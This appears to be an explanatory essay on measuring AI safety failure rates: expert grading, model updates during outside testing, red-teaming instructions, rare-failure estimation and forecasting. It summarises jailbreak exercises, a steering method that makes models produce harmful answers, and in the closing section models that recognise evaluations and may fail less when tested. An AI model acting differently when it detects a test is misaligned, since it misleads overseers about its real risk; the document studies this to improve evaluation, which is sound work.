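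A tester can sort some disputes into these types by asking experts for their reasons and having them regrade a few responses weeks later. An expert who reverses their own verdict without new information has made a mistake at least once. If two experts have the same facts and still disagree after reading each other's reasons, they probably have different standards. There is a factual answer to whether a procedure would produce a working pathogen, even if nobody is allowed to test it, but deciding how much general advice on the subject is too much is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

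When experts apply different standards, the correction formula no longer applies, because there is no agreed truth against which to measure s and f. Suppose three experts grade the same 300 responses. All three flag 6, exactly two flag another 9, and only one flags another 30. The failure rate is 2% if the experts must be unanimous, 5% by majority vote and 15% if one objection is enough. The average of the three experts' own rates is 7.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of this panel would call a randomly chosen response a failure. A different panel would give a different average, even for the same model.

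Publishing all of these rates shows readers how much the result depends on the choice of standard. A developer with a release threshold also has to decide which rate counts before the labels come back. With a 10% threshold, this model would pass by majority vote but fail if a single objection were enough.

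## What if the model changes, or the pool lacks the dangerous prompts?

A label describes the version of the model that wrote the response. The first batch in the running example comes back after two weeks, and by then the developer may have retrained the model or put a new filter in front of it. The labels are still correct for the old version, but the developer may no longer plan to release it.

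### A fix between rounds

Suppose the first batch gives the results used earlier: no failures among 33 prompts from A, 3 among 33 from B and 14 among 34 from C. The tester reports them, and the developer trains the model to refuse similar requests. The failure rate in C drops from 40% to 5%, and the pool's rate drops from 7.6% to 4.1%.

A tester searching for failures who ignores the fix sends the second batch of 100 to C and finds about 5 failures instead of 40. With the old labels included, C's observed failure rate is 19 in 134, or 14%. That is still above B's 9%, so the tester sends the third batch to C too. The tester finds about 10 failures in the two batches, but would have found 20 by using the same 200 labels on B.

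Putting too many labels in C does less harm when the goal is estimation. Neyman's formula puts 50 of the remaining 200 labels in C with the old rates and only 25 with the new ones, but using the old rates raises the standard error only from 1.21 points to 1.26. Mixing labels from both versions of the model in one estimate is worse. The model would then seem to fail on about 19% of the prompts in C, and the estimate for the pool would average 5.5%, which is too low for the old version and too high for the new one.

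Developers usually fix the failures testers report, so the old labels go out of date first in the strata with the most known failures. Those are also the strata where a discovery rule sends the next batch.

A drop from 40% to 5% is large, but developers have reported changes of that size. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on examples of conflicting instructions. Its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and its robustness to human red-teamers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

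### Models that changed during outside testing

The best-documented case is a collaboration between OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen vulnerability reports and meetings about once a week. If each meeting had led to a change, labels that took two weeks to arrive would have described safeguards two versions old. A US government team found two other vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

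This exercise was a search for weaknesses, so fixing them quickly is useful, and AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. But because fixes change the system during testing, a count of successful attacks from such an exercise combines results from several different systems.

Sometimes nobody outside the company tests the final version. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Google's outside testers worked on an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), did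 not test the final candidate. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. That lets assessors start their slow work early and still check the version that ships.

### Freezing, storing and discounting

The cleanest solution is for the developer to freeze a *snapshot*, a version of the model and its filters that stays available and unchanged until the last batch of labels arrives. All the labels then apply to the same system, and the tester can run new prompts on it at any time. However, the developer has to keep an old version running and either postpone fixes or accept results about a model it has since improved.

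Storing all the responses on the first day, as in the running example, takes less cooperation. But the tester can't send new prompts to the old model, so a prompt written in week three has no response to label.

Neither method shows how the updated model behaves. To find out, the tester can run the pool through the new version and have the judge grade the responses the same day. If the judge described earlier made errors at the same rates on the new model, its flags in C would fall from 220 to about 57. That drop would be a good reason to move the second batch elsewhere before any expert has looked at the new responses, but a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because a judge's accuracy can change with the model it grades. Lamaakal and colleagues likewise use shifts in a model's inputs and confidence to decide when to request more labels. In their tests, a version of the system that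 reacted to such signals but had no label-based limit on the error rate recorded 7 to 11 safety violations per dataset, while the full system recorded at most one.

Rerunning only the 14 prompts from C that failed would exaggerate the fix. The old model's responses vary, so some of those prompts might have passed on a second try anyway. The developer may also have trained on exactly those prompts. If it had fixed only those 14, every reported failure would be gone, but the failure rate in C would have fallen only from 40% to 38.6%. Testing fresh random prompts from C avoids both problems.

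The third option is to keep the old labels but give them less weight. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and Ribeiro de Faria, 2026) analyses two ways of doing this for classifiers that run continuously. With *exponential fading*, each new label multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a number α just below 1. If α is 0.99, a label 100 places back counts 37% as much as the newest, and an estimate from a long stream is about as precise as one from 199 equally weighted labels. With a *sliding window*, only the last W labels count, all equally.

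In the running example, halving the weight of older labels with each new round lowers the estimate for C from 19% to about 11%, still about twice the true 5%. Dropping the first round gives 5% on average. If the model hadn't changed, halving would have made 300 labels only as precise as about 233. Discounting suits gradual changes whose timing is unknown. A tester who knows the date of the update does better by separating the labels from before and after it, and keeping the old labels for A and B only if a few new labels for A and B agree with them.

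Short windows also lose rare events, as Prati and Ribeiro de Faria point out. A window of 100 labels from stratum A contains no failures 37% of the time, so a run of weeks without failures may provide no information about the model.

### An estimate covers only the pool

The pool's failure rate of 7.6% applies to users only to the extent that their requests resemble the pool. It applies even less to attackers, who pick requests that work. Weighting can't correct for prompts outside the pool, because they had no chance of selection.

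Adding prompts to the pool as people think of them can change the failure rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose the model fails on 760 of the original 10,000 prompts. After the first round, red-teamers write 1,000 new prompts, and the model fails on 600 of them. The failure rate rises from 7.6% to 12.4%, although the model is just as safe as before. Adding harmless questions would lower the rate. *ReSI* (2026), a system that alternates automatic red-teaming with retraining, lets both the model and the pool of requests change in every round. That is sensible for improving a model, but the share of successful attacks can't be compared between rounds.

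A tester can keep the measurement stable and still explore by running two samples side by side:

1. Freeze the original pool, and reserve part of every batch for a random sample from it.
2. Use only that sample to estimate the failure rate and to compare rounds.
3. Put new prompts in a separate stratum, with a note of who or what wrote each one, and spend the rest of the batch there.
4. Report the new stratum separately, as a list of failures found, or as a rate if the tester has sampled it at random.

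With the Neyman division, giving only half of the 300 labels to the fixed pool raises the standard error from 1.15 points to about 1.6, but it frees 150 labels for prompts that nobody had thought of at the start. If the tester later adds these prompts to the pool, any comparison with earlier rounds requires the old model's responses to them. The tester can get those from a snapshot of the old model, but not from its stored responses. The developer shouldn't see the prompts in the fixed sample, because training could then lower the rate on the sample without lowering it on the pool.

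### Instructions to red-teamers

New prompts come from people or programs that follow instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some instructions were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others specified a risk area and its subcategories.

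To measure the effect, they took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The same attacking model followed each set to write 100 prompts, which it then refined against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. An automatic judge decided which attacks succeeded.

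| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", compared with 5.3% when they asked for a particular poison, probably because the model was well trained to refuse that request. A tester with only the second set of instructions would have thought the model much safer. In the statistical model that Feffer and colleagues fitted, a typical change in the kind of harm named moved the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, not much less than the 1.31 for a typical change of target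 model.

They conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports this best for the choice of harm and the level of detail, which they assigned themselves. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so the differences in the last two rows may reflect something else about those five texts. No people took part as red-teamers, and the effect on them could be smaller, because a human expert told to look for one poison may still notice another problem.

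For an exploratory sample, testers should use several sets of instructions and record which set produced each prompt. If a category of harm yields no failures, they can check whether any of the instructions asked for it.

### Drawing the pool from real use

To test ordinary use rather than attacks, the developer can draw the pool from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used an automatic grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and took the frequency of each kind as a forecast of its frequency after release.

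The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were compared with the same grader's verdicts on real traffic after release. In 13 cases, misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The simulation predicted better than an assumption of no change in only 11 of 20 categories.

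The rates also varied while a single model was deployed, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during deployment. A rate measured in one month may therefore not hold in the next, even if the model has the same name.

Outside testers rarely have such conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat is a usable substitute for chat products. Neither source is likely to contain many attempts to build a weapon, so testers who care about those still need a pool that people have written for the purpose.

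### Failures too rare to show up

If 300 random labels include no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, so a pool of 10,000 prompts could still contain about 100 that fail. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of labels. A stratified sample can provide even less evidence about its safest stratum. The Neyman division gives stratum A 90 labels, which have a 0.40 probability of including no failures. The tester would need 298 labels in A alone for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

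To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests lead to a failure, a tester needs about 30,000 labels with no failures. The ten part-time experts, who together produce 50 labels a week, would need more than 11 years. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million such requests a day would still produce 100 failures daily.

Storing one response per prompt can also miss failures that appear in only a few of a model's responses to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models. With one response per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe, each giving harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

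Ten thousand tries per request is expensive even with an automatic judge. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and take the average difference.
2. Add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers common.
3. Sample answers from this altered model, and let a judge mark the harmful ones.
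4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, then average over all the samples.

The weight in step 4 works like dividing by a selection probability. Suppose 10% of the altered model's answers to a request are harmful, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original's failure rate on that request is then 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful answer.

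This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have, and far more verdicts than experts can supply. Even one false alarm per 1,000 harmless answers would make a true rate of harmful answers of 1 in 10,000 look like 11 in 10,000. Experts could help correct this error by labelling a sample of the flagged answers.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. Many surrogates and diversity rules assume that paraphrases fail together. This result weakens that assumption, so a pass on one wording may be weak evidence that the model will pass on another.

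### Forecasting from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting how bad the worst of many requests will be from a test with far fewer. The method first estimates p, the probability that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, for each request in the test. For a large class of distributions, the highest values of the score −log(−log p) lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the larger number of requests.

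For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 100. The logarithm of p has halved as the group became ten times smaller. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a p of about 1 in 10, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 3. Even if the test produced no failures, the forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger will include a request that causes a failure about a third of the time.

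Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk of the worst request in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. These predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, compared with 86% for predictions from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error in the first set was about a factor of 50, so some predictions must have been very far off. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

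Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that test were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. No experts judged whether any of the instructions would work.

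The forecasts also assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt to the model, though real attackers do. Angell and colleagues combined their own estimates with a related forecast, and the combined forecast was accurate on requests left out of the test. But they had divided the rewordings at random, so versions of the same requests would have been both in the test and among those left out. This made the left-out requests easier to predict than requests on a new subject.

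For a tester with 300 expert labels, forecasts like these are a supplement. Sampling 100 answers for each of 100 prompts requires 10,000 verdicts, which only a judge can provide. The experts can check the judge on the few prompts with the highest estimated risk, since those prompts determine the forecast.

### When the model recognises a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of standard evaluations as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. In a set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 27% of the time, compared with about twice in 10,000 real conversations. Apollo Research found signs that the newer GPT-6 Astra was aware of being evaluated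 in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, though it won't necessarily. Suppose a model would fail on 7.6% of the pool's prompts in real use, with the failures spread evenly, but it recognises half the prompts as tests and never fails on those. The measured failure rate would then be 3.8%, even if experts labelled the entire pool correctly. No allocation rule can remove this error, because it is in the responses before anyone chooses which ones to label.

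More realistic prompts help. The model classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Replaying is harder for dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic and tend to look like tests. The remaining step is to compare the forecast with what happens after release, as Williams and colleagues did, preferably while few people have access. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI described returning a model to internal use in stages after problems had emerged, and said of pre-deployment tests that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss".
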